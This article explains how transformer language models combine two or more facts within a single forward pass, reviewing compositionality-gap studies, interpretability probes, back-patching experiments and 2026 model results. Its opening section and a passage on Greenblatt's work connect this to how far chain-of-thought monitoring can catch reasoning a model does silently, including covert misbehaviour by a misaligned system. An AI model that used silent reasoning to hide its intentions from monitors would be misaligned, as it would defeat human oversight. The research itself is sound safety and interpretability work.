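# Latent multi-hop reasoning in a single forward pass: why language models resolve the first step too late, and whether self-report meets the same limit

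## One forward pass and the two-hop question

In latent multi-hop reasoning, a language model combines two or more remembered facts into an answer without writing down any step in between. The usual test is a question with two links. To complete the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to recall that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. The example comes from *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), whose dataset contains 82,020 such queries built from Wikidata. Language models that can recall both facts often still get the answer wrong when they must give it at once. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024), a model can name Yoko Ono if it first writes out that the performer is John Lennon, but the same model frequently fails if it has to name her immediately.

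This failure matters partly because of AI safety. A human or another program can inspect a model's written reasoning, its chain of thought, for signs of intended misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that such inspection is most dependable on tasks that a model cannot do without writing, so it matters how much a model can work out silently. Self-report may raise a similar problem. A model that describes its own internal state must first compute the state and then compute a description of it, which looks like a two-hop question.

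Three claims about the failure should be kept separate. The first is that models fail, which counting wrong answers can show. The second is that they fail because the network runs out of layers. This is a claim about mechanism, and other mechanisms could produce the same wrong answers. The third is that no transformer with a fixed number of layers could ever succeed. This is a mathematical claim, and wrong answers from particular models cannot establish it.

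### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, the title "Imagine" ends with the token "gine". The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The open models that Biran and colleagues examined have 32 to 80 layers.

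A hidden state is the vector that the model holds at one token position after one layer. Write h(i, n) for the hidden state at position i after layer n. Each layer contains two parts, an attention sublayer and an MLP sublayer (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network), and each part adds something to the vector already there. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give the update as

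h(i, n) = h(i, n−1) + a(i, n) + m(i, n)

where a is the attention sublayer's contribution and m the MLP's. Because layers add to the vector and do not overwrite it, a result from a low layer can persist all the way up.

After the last layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary against the hidden state at the final position and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. One run of the network from input tokens to this prediction is called a forward pass. An answer such as "Yoko Ono" may take several tokens, but the first one commits the model to it, so a model that answers immediately has to work it out within a single pass.

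Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. At each layer, several attention heads compute weights over the positions, then add a weighted mixture of the vectors there to the position being updated. A mask sets the weight on every later position to zero, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The MLP sublayer works on one position at a time, multiplying its vector by one matrix, applying a nonlinear function, and multiplying the result by a second matrix. Researchers often treat the MLP as a memory in which some input patterns activate particular inner units, and those units add associated content to the vector.

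Geva and colleagues traced how these parts work together when GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early models with 48 and 28 layers, recall a single fact from prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Early MLP sublayers first add many attributes associated with Beats Music to the state at the subject's last token. Information about the relation, "is owned by", then reaches the final position. In the upper layers, attention heads at that position extract the relevant attribute, "Apple", from the subject's state.

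The experiments behind this account mostly involved switching off parts of the model. When Geva and colleagues zeroed the early MLP updates in GPT-2, ten consecutive layers at a time, the share of subject-related words among the top fifty tokens decodable from the subject's state fell by about 88 percent. Zeroing attention updates reduced it by less than 30 percent. Attention played the larger role in extraction. In 68.2 percent of queries, at least one attention update at the final position had the eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3 percent for MLP updates. The researchers also found attention heads whose own parameters link the subject to the answer, in about 30 percent of extraction events in GPT-2 and 39 percent in GPT-J. So "facts live in the MLPs" is only a fair first approximation for these two models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*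 (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, by contrast, early attention layers contribute more to recall at the last subject token than the MLPs do.

### Which way information flows

Within a forward pass, what layer n computes at position i is available only to layers above n, at position i or later positions. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) points out that this limit applies even when a model generates text token by token. The model has already computed the high-layer states of all earlier tokens before it starts on the next one, but the low layers at the new position cannot use them, because each layer attends only to states from the layer beneath it.

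Fan and colleagues showed this limit with a toy task. Models received an agent's starting position on a small grid and 100 random moves and turns, and had to give its final location. A standard transformer computes each new location at least one layer above the one it came from, so it soon runs out of layers if it tries to track the agent step by step. It reached 68 percent accuracy, while a modified transformer whose lowest layer could read the high-layer results of earlier tokens reached 100 percent.

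A standard transformer passes information from later layers back to earlier ones through its output. Once the model has written a token, that token becomes input to the next forward pass, where every layer can work on it. Korbak and colleagues describe chain of thought as a working memory and as the only path by which information gets from later layers to earlier ones. A model that writes "John Lennon" before answering has turned a result from somewhere in its upper layers into input for layer 1.

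Writing the name gives the model extra layers, but it also changes the form of the information. Inside the network, "John Lennon" may exist as a vector suited to producing the name as output, whereas looking up Lennon's spouse may need the kind of vector that results from reading the name. Balesni and colleagues propose this mismatch as a reason silent two-hop answers fail, and a written token removes it. Since writing the name would fix either problem, the success of chain of thought cannot by itself show that a lack of layers caused the failure.

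### The two hops and their order

A fact, in the notation of Biran and colleagues, is a triplet: an entity, a relation and a second entity. A two-hop question joins two triplets that share a member,

(e1, r1, e2) = (Imagine, performer, John Lennon)

(e2, r2, e3) = (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono)

and a hop is one step of recall, from an entity and a relation to the next entity. The shared member e2 is the bridge entity. It is the answer to the first hop and the input to the second, and it appears nowhere in the prompt.

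Two positions matter most. The first, t1, is the last token of the first-hop description, here the end of "Imagine". The second, t2, is the last token of the prompt, "is", from which the model makes its prediction. Because of the mask, the hidden states at "spouse" and "performer" can contain nothing about the song, which comes later, so t1 is the first position where the model has the information it needs to identify Lennon. On the natural route to the answer, the model would resolve "the performer of Imagine" to Lennon at t1, carry the result to t2 by attention, and look up the spouse in the remaining layers. A model can also answer correctly without two-hop reasoning, by a shortcut that skips the bridge entity, such as a remembered association between the song and Yoko Ono.

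The natural route works only if the two facts become available in the right order. Balesni and colleagues give the simplest case of failure. Suppose the model recalls the performer at layer 20, but the marriage is stored only at layer 10. Layer 10 has already run at t1 by the time the state there contains Lennon. Layer 10 at t2 can't use the name either, because it can read only the state of t1 after layer 9. From layer 21 upward, the name is available at both positions, but none of those layers stores the marriage.

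If facts were spread evenly across the layers, the first would sit below the second about half the time, so the layer-ordering problem alone would allow roughly 50 percent of two-hop answers to succeed. Balesni and colleagues regard that as a lower bound, since a model may store some facts more than once. The figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If a 32-layer model stores each fact in one randomly chosen layer, and the second fact must sit at least eight layers above the first to leave time for finishing the first recall and moving the result to t2, the chance of success is about 29 percent. If there is no eight-layer requirement and each fact has two random locations, the chance is about 83 percent.

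The recall experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J also make it doubtful that a model stores each fact in only one place. Early MLPs supply much of the content, but the heads that link particular subjects to particular answers are mostly in the upper half of GPT-2, between layers 24 and 45. A model that resolves the bridge entity late might still retrieve the second fact from those heads. Geva and colleagues also note that in earlier work on model editing, researchers changed a fact by altering weights outside the place where it appeared to be stored. The layer-20 example describes a possible mechanism of failure, and how often it occurs in real models is an empirical question. It doesn't prove that two-hop recall is impossible in a single pass, because the same network would answer correctly if it had a second copy of the marriage at layer 25.

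### Looking inside a forward pass

To find out whether Lennon appears at layer 8, at layer 20, or not at all, researchers need a way to interpret hidden states. The logit lens is one of the oldest and least compute-intensive methods. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the network and converts it into token probabilities, as the model normally does only at the end. If "John" ranks high at t1 after layer 12, that state probably encodes something about Lennon.

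We learn much less from a blank result. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens fails to extract plausible predictions from several model families, because layers can represent the same feature in different ways. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. Their tuned lens learns a separate correction for each layer so that the decoded prediction matches the model's final one as closely as possible. This makes it good at tracking the next token, but at t1 the next token is "is", so the tuned lens could miss a bridge entity that the model isn't going to output.

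*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the restriction to single tokens by having the model put its own hidden state into words. The method inserts a state from one prompt into the processing of another and lets the model continue from there. For the running example, Biran and colleagues run the "Imagine" prompt and save the state at t1 after some layer. They then run a second prompt that lists a few names, each with a short description, and ends in a placeholder "x". They replace the state at "x" with the saved one and check whether the text that follows describes John Lennon.

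Patchscopes can show a representation forming across layers. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied it to "Diana, Princess of Wales" in the model Vicuna 13B, the state at the last token yielded a country in the United Kingdom after the first two layers, a royal title after the fourth, and Diana herself after the sixth. But the layers that run after the insertion can add knowledge of their own, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge. A state that holds only "performer of Imagine" might produce "John Lennon" because the second run finished the recall. Patchscopes therefore shows what the model can derive from a state with further computation, which may be more than the state contained.

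Other methods interfere with the computation and measure the effect on the answer. Attention knockout blocks one position from attending to another over a range of layers. If the model stops saying "Yoko Ono" when t2 can no longer attend to t1 in layers 12 to 18, then t2 was getting important information from t1 in those layers. Geva and colleagues used the method on single facts, where blocking the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Knockout shows where information moved but not what it was, which could be the song title, the singer or the finished answer. Information may also have moved at a layer below the blocked ones, so researchers usually block several layers together.

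Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with a state from another run. For example, one could take the state at t1 from a prompt about a different song and insert it at the same position and layer in the "Imagine" prompt. If the model then names the spouse of the other song's performer, the state at that point influences the answer. But the swap replaces the whole vector, which also encodes the other song's title, so a changed answer does not by itself show that the performer's identity caused the change.

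In every result of this kind, what an observer can decode may differ from what the model uses. Belrose and colleagues note that probes, small classifiers trained on hidden states, can pick up features with no bearing on the model's performance. They therefore checked their lens by erasing the features it relied on most, and found that those features also tended to have a disproportionate influence on the model's output. The difficulty is sharper for two-hop questions, since a model could form "John Lennon" at t1 and then fail to look up his spouse, or reach "Yoko Ono" by a shortcut without using his name. Finding the bridge entity in a hidden state is therefore evidence only for the first hop. To get evidence that the second hop used it, researchers have to change the bridge entity and find a corresponding change in the answer.

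## How often models combine two facts without writing anything down

A model can fail a two-hop question because it never learned who performed "Imagine", or because it knows both facts and doesn't put them together. In 2023 Press and colleagues introduced a measure that isolates the second kind of failure, the compositionality gap. Researchers first ask the model for each fact on its own and keep only the questions where it gets both right. The gap is the share of these that it still gets wrong as two-hop questions:

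gap = (both single facts right, two-hop answer wrong) / (both single facts right)

Here is an invented example with 100 two-hop questions.

| First fact | Second fact | Questions | Two-hop answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| known | known | 50 | 20 |
| known | not known | 20 | 2 |
| not known | known | 20 | 3 |
| not known | not known | 10 | 0 |

The model gets 25 of 100 questions right, but the gap depends only on the 50 questions in the first row. The model misses 30 of those, so the gap is 60 percent. The other 45 wrong answers may just reflect missing knowledge.

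Now suppose a larger model knows both facts for 80 questions and answers 32 of them correctly. It gets more questions right than the smaller model, but its gap is still 60 percent. Press and colleagues found this pattern in the models of their time. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* that accuracy on single facts rose faster with model size than accuracy on multi-hop questions, so the gap did not shrink. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that the gap persisted up to 175 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3. Later models have done better on some kinds of question.

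### Right answers without two hops

In the invented table, the model correctly answered five of the 50 questions (10 percent) where it lacked at least one of the facts, presumably by some other route. If other routes work equally often when the model knows both facts, they account for about five of the 20 right answers in the first row. Excluding those five questions leaves 15 right answers out of 45, and the gap grows from 60 to 67 percent. The true correction is probably larger, because a model learns both the single facts and the shortcuts from text about famous people.

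A shortcut such as the link from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono can form when two names often appear together in the training text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. But Johansson is an American actress, and if her name often appears near "United States" in the training text, a model could answer correctly without using the year.

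The same question is also easy to guess, since the United States has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other country. A researcher can test for guessing by deleting the actress from the prompt and checking whether the answer changes. This does not detect a link between Johansson and the United States, because deleting her name removes it too. To detect that link, the researcher has to keep the name and delete the relation. For example, if a model completes the nonsensical "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono", it did not need to know who performed the song.

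Tests like these examine the model's behaviour but not its training data. Biran and colleagues filtered out behavioural shortcuts when they evaluated models, but Karmim and colleagues point out that the two facts may still have appeared together in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. If so, the model could answer correctly because it memorised them together. Researchers can address this directly by searching the training text and discarding any question whose first entity and answer appear in the same document. Developers of proprietary models don't publish that text, so for those models researchers can only exclude pairs that might have appeared together.

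A model can also remember the two-hop fact itself. Some descriptions are so common that they work almost like names. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives the example of "17th US president", which a model can convert to "Andrew Johnson" as soon as it reads the words. A question about that president's birthday is then closer to one hop than two.

Greenblatt, the chief scientist at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, tried to avoid this by combining unrelated facts. One of his questions is who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. That number is 43, so the answer is the 1943 winner, and hardly any document would link technetium to that chemist in this way. Greenblatt also chose question templates with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5 percent.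 He applied the same rule to the intermediate values.

The questions that remain after strict controls are about unusual combinations of facts, but in ordinary use a model often has to combine closely related ones. Greenblatt makes this point about covert misbehaviour, arguing that the information a misaligned system needed would be much more closely associated than the hops in his questions. Scores on filtered questions are therefore better evidence that a model can combine facts than of how often it does so in practice.

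### Two hops inside LLaMA-2

In 2024, Yang and colleagues looked for traces of the two hops inside the network instead of filtering questions. They tested three of Meta's LLaMA-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, on 45,595 prompts covering 52 combinations of relations. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. The researchers assumed that a model can follow several routes to an answer at once, so they measured how often the two-hop route was active, even if another route determined the output, rather than counting right answers.

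Their first measure, the entity recall score, applies the logit lens at t1, here the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'". For each layer l, it records the log probability that the lens gives to the first token of the bridge entity's name:

recall(l) = log p(l, "Stevie")

Yang and colleagues then replaced "Superstition" with "Thriller", or "the singer of" with "a plagiarist of", and checked whether the original prompt scored higher for "Stevie". If the model were not resolving the description, the original would score higher about half the time.

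The second measure, the consistency score, compares the model's predictions for two prompts, the two-hop prompt and "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Call the two probability distributions p2 and p1. Then

consistency = −½ H(p2, p1) − ½ H(p1, p2)

where H is cross-entropy, which is high when one distribution predicts the other badly. A higher consistency score means that the model treats the two prompts more alike. The measure works even when the model is wrong about Stevie Wonder's mother, because it compares the two-hop answer with whatever the model says about her when asked directly.

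To connect the two measures, the researchers calculated whether slightly changing the hidden state at t1 in the direction that raises the recall score fastest would raise or lower consistency. If strengthening recall of "Stevie" makes the model's output on the two-hop prompt more like its output on the direct one, the model is apparently using the bridge entity for the second hop. In a randomly initialised model, consistency rose in about half of cases, as expected.

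The table gives the percentage of prompts that passed each test, at the layer where the percentage was highest.

| Test | Chance | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, song replaced | 50 | 71 | 72 | 78 |
| First hop, relation replaced | 50 | 63 | 64 | 76 |
| Second hop | 50 | 64 | 65 | 61 |
| Both hops, song replaced | 25 | 46 | 43 | 45 |
| Both hops, relation replaced | 25 | 38 | 37 | 43 |

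Yang and colleagues found substantial evidence that models perform the first hop, such as identifying a song's singer as Stevie Wonder, and this evidence gets stronger with model size. The evidence for the second hop, using the singer's identity to find his mother, is moderate and does not get stronger with size. They suggest that this difference could explain why the compositionality gap did not shrink in larger models.

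Part of the improvement in the first-hop rate with model size may come from better next-word prediction. When the researchers replaced the song, the rate peaked at the last layer in all three models, where the score is nearly the same as the probability that the model would write "Stevie" as its next word. A bridge entity that appears at that layer also can't help with the second hop, since no layers remain. When the researchers replaced the relation, the rate peaked much earlier in the 7B model, at layer 20, but at layer 75 of 80 in the 70B model.

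The joint figures are less impressive than they look next to 25 percent. For the 7B model, the success rates for the separate hops, 71 and 64 percent, multiply to 45 percent, and the measured rate for both hops together is 46 percent. This comparison is rough because the peaks come from slightly different layers, but it gives no sign that a successful first hop made a successful second hop more likely. However, the method looks at one layer at a time and only at the first token of a name, so it could miss two-hop reasoning spread over several layers. Yang and colleagues therefore regard their results as a possible lower bound.

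Results also varied widely between types of question, which the averages don't show. In the 70B model, up to 38 of the 52 types passed the first-hop test in more than 80 percent of prompts. For the second hop, the number of types above 80 percent fell from ten in the 7B model to seven and then five in the larger ones. At most 12 types showed strong evidence of both hops. The paper's abstract describes the route as active in more than 80 percent of prompts of these types, but the threshold for both hops together was 64 percent (80 percent of 80 percent).

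One type that passed this threshold in every model asks for the anthem of the country led by a given president, as in "The national anthem of the country led by president Lazarus Chakwera is named". Another type with strong results on each hop separately asks for the president of the country with a given anthem. The bridge entity in both types is a country.

### Countries and years

Countries also stood out in the 2025 evaluation by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, which scored answers and tried to rule out shortcuts. The researchers chose relations and facts for which the first entity and the answer were unlikely to have appeared together in training, and excluded queries where they might have. They also removed cases that a model could solve by guessing or by using wording in the question that gives away part of the answer.

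Their main measure, latent composability, is the share of questions a model answers correctly without writing anything down, among those for which it knows both single facts. It equals 100 percent minus the compositionality gap. The best models reached 80 percent when the bridge entity was a country. When it was a year, as in the Johansson question, the best result was about 5 percent.

This contrast counts against any simple statement that language models can or cannot do two-hop reasoning in one pass. Both kinds of question have two hops, and a given model has the same number of layers for each, so the number of hops alone can't explain the difference. A shortage of layers might still contribute if the model resolves the bridge entity at different layers for countries and years. The number of candidates doesn't obviously explain the difference either, since there are roughly 200 countries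 and the birth years of most famous people fall within a comparable range.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues could decode the bridge entity from the models' internal representations more often for the kinds of question that the models answered well. This is consistent with models failing at the first hop on at least some questions where the bridge entity is a year. But the finding is a correlation, and the representation could be a by-product of whatever makes questions with a country as the bridge entity easier.

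The researchers report that models did much better with a chain of thought than without one. So the models had the knowledge for many of the questions they failed without one, and could combine it when they were allowed to write out the steps.

### Immediate answers in 2026

Balesni and colleagues describe the earlier evidence on latent two-hop reasoning as mixed, and results from newer models make it harder to defend the claim that models generally fail at it. In Greenblatt's tests, published in January 2026, a model had to begin its response with the answer, and even a short lead-in sentence counted as an error. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

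| Model and prompt | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, question only | 17 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4, with filler | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, question only | 46 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, with filler | 60 | 34 |

GPT-4, released in 2023, got 9.7 percent of two-hop and 3.9 percent of three-hop questions right. Every model scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Newer models were not always better. For example, Claude Opus 4 outperformed its successor, Opus 4.5.

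The filler consisted of the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. It contains no information about the answer, but it gives the model more token positions at which to compute. It does not send results from upper layers back to lower ones, because the model reads these tokens and does not write them. For the questions that Gemini 3 Pro answered only when given filler, the model therefore had enough layers, and something else had prevented it from answering without filler.

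Greenblatt checked the single facts with Opus 4.5, which got 99.7 percent right. If Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 know them about equally well, the compositionality gap is around 40 percent with filler and 54 percent without for Gemini 3 Pro, and 69 and 83 percent for Opus 4. These values depend on the choice of facts. When Greenblatt switched to facts he considered more prominent, accuracy with filler rose from 31 to 52 percent for Opus 4 but fell from 60 to 53 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, possibly because it behaved erratically in the test.

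The Gemini results are also less certain because users cannot switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's response for it, marked any response that included reasoning as incorrect, and limited responses to 20 tokens, but some hidden reasoning might have gone unreported. He put the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a bit less than 10 percent, partly because Gemini 3 Pro still failed at four-hop questions, which hidden reasoning would have made easy.

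A second experiment in the same post compares recalling two facts with using one result to look up another. Greenblatt asked for the sum of two unrelated numbers that a model can recall in parallel, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died. Opus 4.5 got 85.7 percent of these right with the problem repeated five times in the prompt, and Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0 percent with filler. Greenblatt then asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. Accuracy fell to 7.3 percent for Opus 4.5 and 36.0 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.5 could usually compute the sum, and it knows elements' atomic numbers well, so most of its errors probably arose in using the sum to look up the element. The sum may have arrived too late, or in a form that the lookup could not use.

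In January 2023 Leo Gao, who expected language models to keep struggling with such combinations, proposed a version of this question as a test for the end of 2025. The task was to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Euler died at 76, so the answer is element 82, lead. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80 percent of the time with filler and 20 percent without. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed in all 128 attempts.

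The newest figures come from Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (September 2026), which compared two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts written for the purpose. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens for every response. In one group of prompts, the model must find the inventor an airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. These prompts differ in how indirectly they identify the airport's city.

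| How the prompt identifies the city | Astra, % right | Sol, % right |
|---|---|---|
| Names it: Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. Subramani roughly estimates that Astra manages four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. The study is informal, and Subramani chose the published examples because they were instructive. Each percentage comes from 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so the difference between 70 and 62 percent may be due to chance, and even a firm result for one question is weak evidence about others. Still, a remembered answer can't easily explain a score of 100 percent on a newly invented question.

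Astra may not be an ordinary transformer. Subramani treats it as a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once, and suspects that looping helps by giving the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* traces the claim about Astra's design to a report by The Information. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called that reporting "confused" but did not deny that the company had used the technique. If Astra does loop, its results show what a model can do without writing anything down, but not what it can do in one run through a fixed stack of layers.

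## Where the bridge entity appears, and the test of moving it back to earlier layers

Biran and colleagues suggest that a model that can't name the performer's spouse may have identified Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the fact about his marriage. This late-resolution hypothesis is a specific version of the claim that models fail because they run out of layers. To test it, the researchers compared the layers at which each step appears in solved and failed questions. They also copied hidden states from later layers into earlier ones to see whether the model would then answer correctly.

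### Solved and failed questions

To build their 82,020 queries, Biran and colleagues picked bridge entities with many statements in Wikidata, then joined a fact that leads to each entity with a fact that leads on from it. They tested six open models: LLaMA 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, LLaMA 3 with 8 and 70 billion, and Pythia with 6.9 and 12 billion. After they removed the queries that each model could answer by a behavioural shortcut, between 70,334 and 74,056 remained per model.

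The researchers drew two sets of these questions for each model. In the solved set, the model answers both the two-hop question and the first hop correctly. In the failed set, it gets both single facts right but the two-hop question wrong. To balance the sets, they took at most 100 solved and 50 failed questions for each type of bridge entity, which left 172 to 656 solved and 202 to 595 failed questions per model.

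The two sets contain different questions, so a difference between them may reflect the kind of question as well as the model's success. For example, models combine facts much more easily when the bridge entity is a country than when it is a year. Sampling by type reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### From the song title to the last token

The researchers first used Patchscopes to look for Lennon at t1, the end of "Imagine". They saved the hidden state there after each layer, inserted it at every layer of the second prompt, and sampled three continuations each time. In a 32-layer model, this produced nearly 100 continuations per saved state. If any of them named the bridge entity, the researchers counted the entity as present in that state.

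They then tested whether information moved from t1 to t2, the last token of the prompt. They applied attention knockout between the two positions, seven consecutive layers at a time, and checked whether the model lost the correct answer. They also counted a transfer if Patchscopes found the bridge entity at t2, or if the bridge entity was the top token in an attention or MLP update there. Finally, they used Patchscopes to look for the answer, Yoko Ono, at t2.

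The table shows how often they detected each step in solved questions, and the average layer at which it first appeared.

| Model (layers) | Bridge entity at t1 | Transfer to t2 | Answer at t2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 56%, layer 8.9 | 86%, layer 12.8 | 73%, layer 16.2 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 49%, layer 7.7 | 82%, layer 15.5 | 71%, layer 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 46%, layer 8.9 | 78%, layer 10.2 | 74%, layer 13.5 |
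| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 63%, layer 27.1 | 90%, layer 29.1 | 86%, layer 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75%, layer 5.4 | 97%, layer 11.9 | 80%, layer 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73%, layer 5.0 | 94%, layer 11.2 | 77%, layer 13.5 |

The averages follow the expected order in all six models: the bridge entity appears at the end of the song title, then information moves to the last token, and then the answer appears there. Biran and colleagues call this a sequential latent reasoning pathway. A later paper, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), uses the logit lens and describes a similar sequence. By layer 5 of the model it examines, the bridge entity has a high probability at the position of the first relation. Above that layer, the probability of the answer starts to rise at the position of the second relation.

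The layer numbers are approximate. Patchscopes can complete a recall that was unfinished in the saved state, so the model may resolve the bridge entity later than the table suggests. The logit lens can also give very different results. When Yang and colleagues used it on LLaMA-2, some of their evidence for the first hop peaked in the last layer.

In LLaMA 2 13B, Patchscopes found the bridge entity at t1 in two separate groups of layers. States from the early layers produced the name after further processing. States from the later layers produced it almost only when the researchers inserted them after the final layer, which amounts to using the logit lens. A late state may therefore contain Lennon's name in a form that is ready for output but of little use to earlier layers.

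The results at t2 fit the pathway less well. Patchscopes detected the bridge entity there in only 34 to 75 percent of solved questions. In three of the six models, it first appeared, on average, in a later layer than the answer did. In LLaMA 3 70B, for example, the averages were layer 35.2 for the bridge entity and 30.7 for the answer. If the model looks up Lennon's spouse at t2 by first representing Lennon there, the bridge entity should appear before the answer. The averages cover different subsets of questions, so they don't prove that the answer came first in any single question, but they are a reason to doubt that every solved question strictly follows the pathway.

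Biran and colleagues also examined which sublayers at t2 promote the token that the model finally outputs. In every model, that token ranked first in MLP updates more often than in attention updates on solved questions (68.5 versus 28.8 percent in LLaMA 2 13B). Geva and colleagues had found the opposite for single facts in GPT-2. The upper MLPs may have been strengthening an answer that was already there rather than looking up the second fact, because in LLaMA 2 13B these updates first occurred around layer 33, while Patchscopes could find the answer around layer 17.

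### Comparing the layers in failed questions

The late-resolution hypothesis predicts that the bridge entity appears later when the model fails. The next table shows the difference between the two sets in the average layer where each step appears. A positive number means the step appeared later in failed questions.

| Model | Bridge entity at t1 | Transfer to t2 | Answer at t2 |
|---|---|---|---|
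| LLaMA 2 7B | +0.2 | −4.7 | +1.3 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | −0.3 | +1.5 | 0.0 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | +3.0 | −2.7 | +3.7 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | +2.1 | −9.1 | +5.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −0.5 | −3.9 | −0.5 |
| Pythia 12B | +1.3 | −2.0 | +3.7 |

The prediction holds in four models and fails in two. LLaMA 3 8B has the clearest delay, with the bridge entity first appearing on average at layer 11.9 in failed questions and 8.9 in solved ones. In LLaMA 2 7B the delay is a fifth of a layer, which seems too short to keep the model from retrieving a fact. The researchers report no measure of spread for these averages, so it is hard to tell which differences could be due to chance.

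The averages also leave out every question for which Patchscopes never found the bridge entity. In LLaMA 2 7B, it found the entity in 56 percent of solved questions but only 41 percent of failed ones, so some of this model's failures may involve a weak or missing first hop rather than a late one. In LLaMA 3 8B, the rate is 46 percent in both sets, and only the layer where the entity appears differs.

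The transfer to t2 comes earlier in failed questions in five of the six models. In LLaMA 2 7B and both LLaMA 3 models, it even comes before the average layer at which the bridge entity appears at t1. This suggests that questions might also fail because information about "Imagine" moves to t2 before the model has identified Lennon as the performer.

However, Biran and colleagues measured the transfer differently for the two sets. For solved questions, they counted blocking attention as evidence only if the model no longer gave the correct answer. Failed questions had no correct answer to lose, so the researchers counted any change in the generated text. This looser criterion makes detection in a low layer more likely, which may be partly or entirely why the transfer appears earlier in failed questions.

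The researchers also found the correct answer at t2 in 33 to 65 percent of failed questions. Patchscopes may have completed the second hop when it inserted the state into a low layer of the second prompt. That would fit the late-resolution hypothesis, because it would mean that lower layers could have found the spouse. Alternatively, the upper layers may have contained the fact and retrieved Yoko Ono, but a different candidate scored higher.

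### Back-patching

Comparing layers can only show correlation, so Biran and colleagues also intervened. Their method, back-patching, copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, then continues the forward pass. For a position i in a model with L layers, it works as follows.

1. Run the prompt and save the hidden state h(i, s) after a source layer s.
2. Run the same prompt again up to a target layer t, where t is lower than s.
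3. Replace h(i, t) with the saved state h(i, s).
4. Continue through layers t+1 to L and generate an answer, always choosing the most probable token.
5. Repeat this for other pairs of s and t. Count the question as repaired if at least one pair produces the correct answer.

Suppose again that the model identifies Lennon at layer 20 but stores his marriage only at layer 10. Copying the state from layer 20 into layer 5 lets layer 10 process a state that already contains Lennon. The copied state then passes through layers 6 to 20 a second time, so a 32-layer model effectively gets 15 more layers at that position. Back-patching adds no parameters and needs no training, and the experimenter doesn't have to know that the bridge entity is Lennon.

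Ghandeharioun and colleagues had previously tried a related intervention on multi-step questions in Vicuna 13B. They kept only the 46 of 1,104 questions for which the model represented each of the two facts correctly on its own. Inserting states worked best when the target layer was between 6 and 16. They suggest that insertion at higher layers fails because the model has by then processed the second relation and copied the result to the last position.

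Biran and colleagues ran their test separately at t1 and t2. The table gives the percentage of failed questions that at least one pair of layers repaired, along with the number of possible pairs, L(L−1)/2.

| Model | Possible pairs | Repaired at t1 | Repaired at t2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 496 | 41 | 42 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 780 | 32 | 36 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 496 | 39 | 47 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 3,160 | 57 | 58 |
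| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 66 | 56 |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 63 | 62 |

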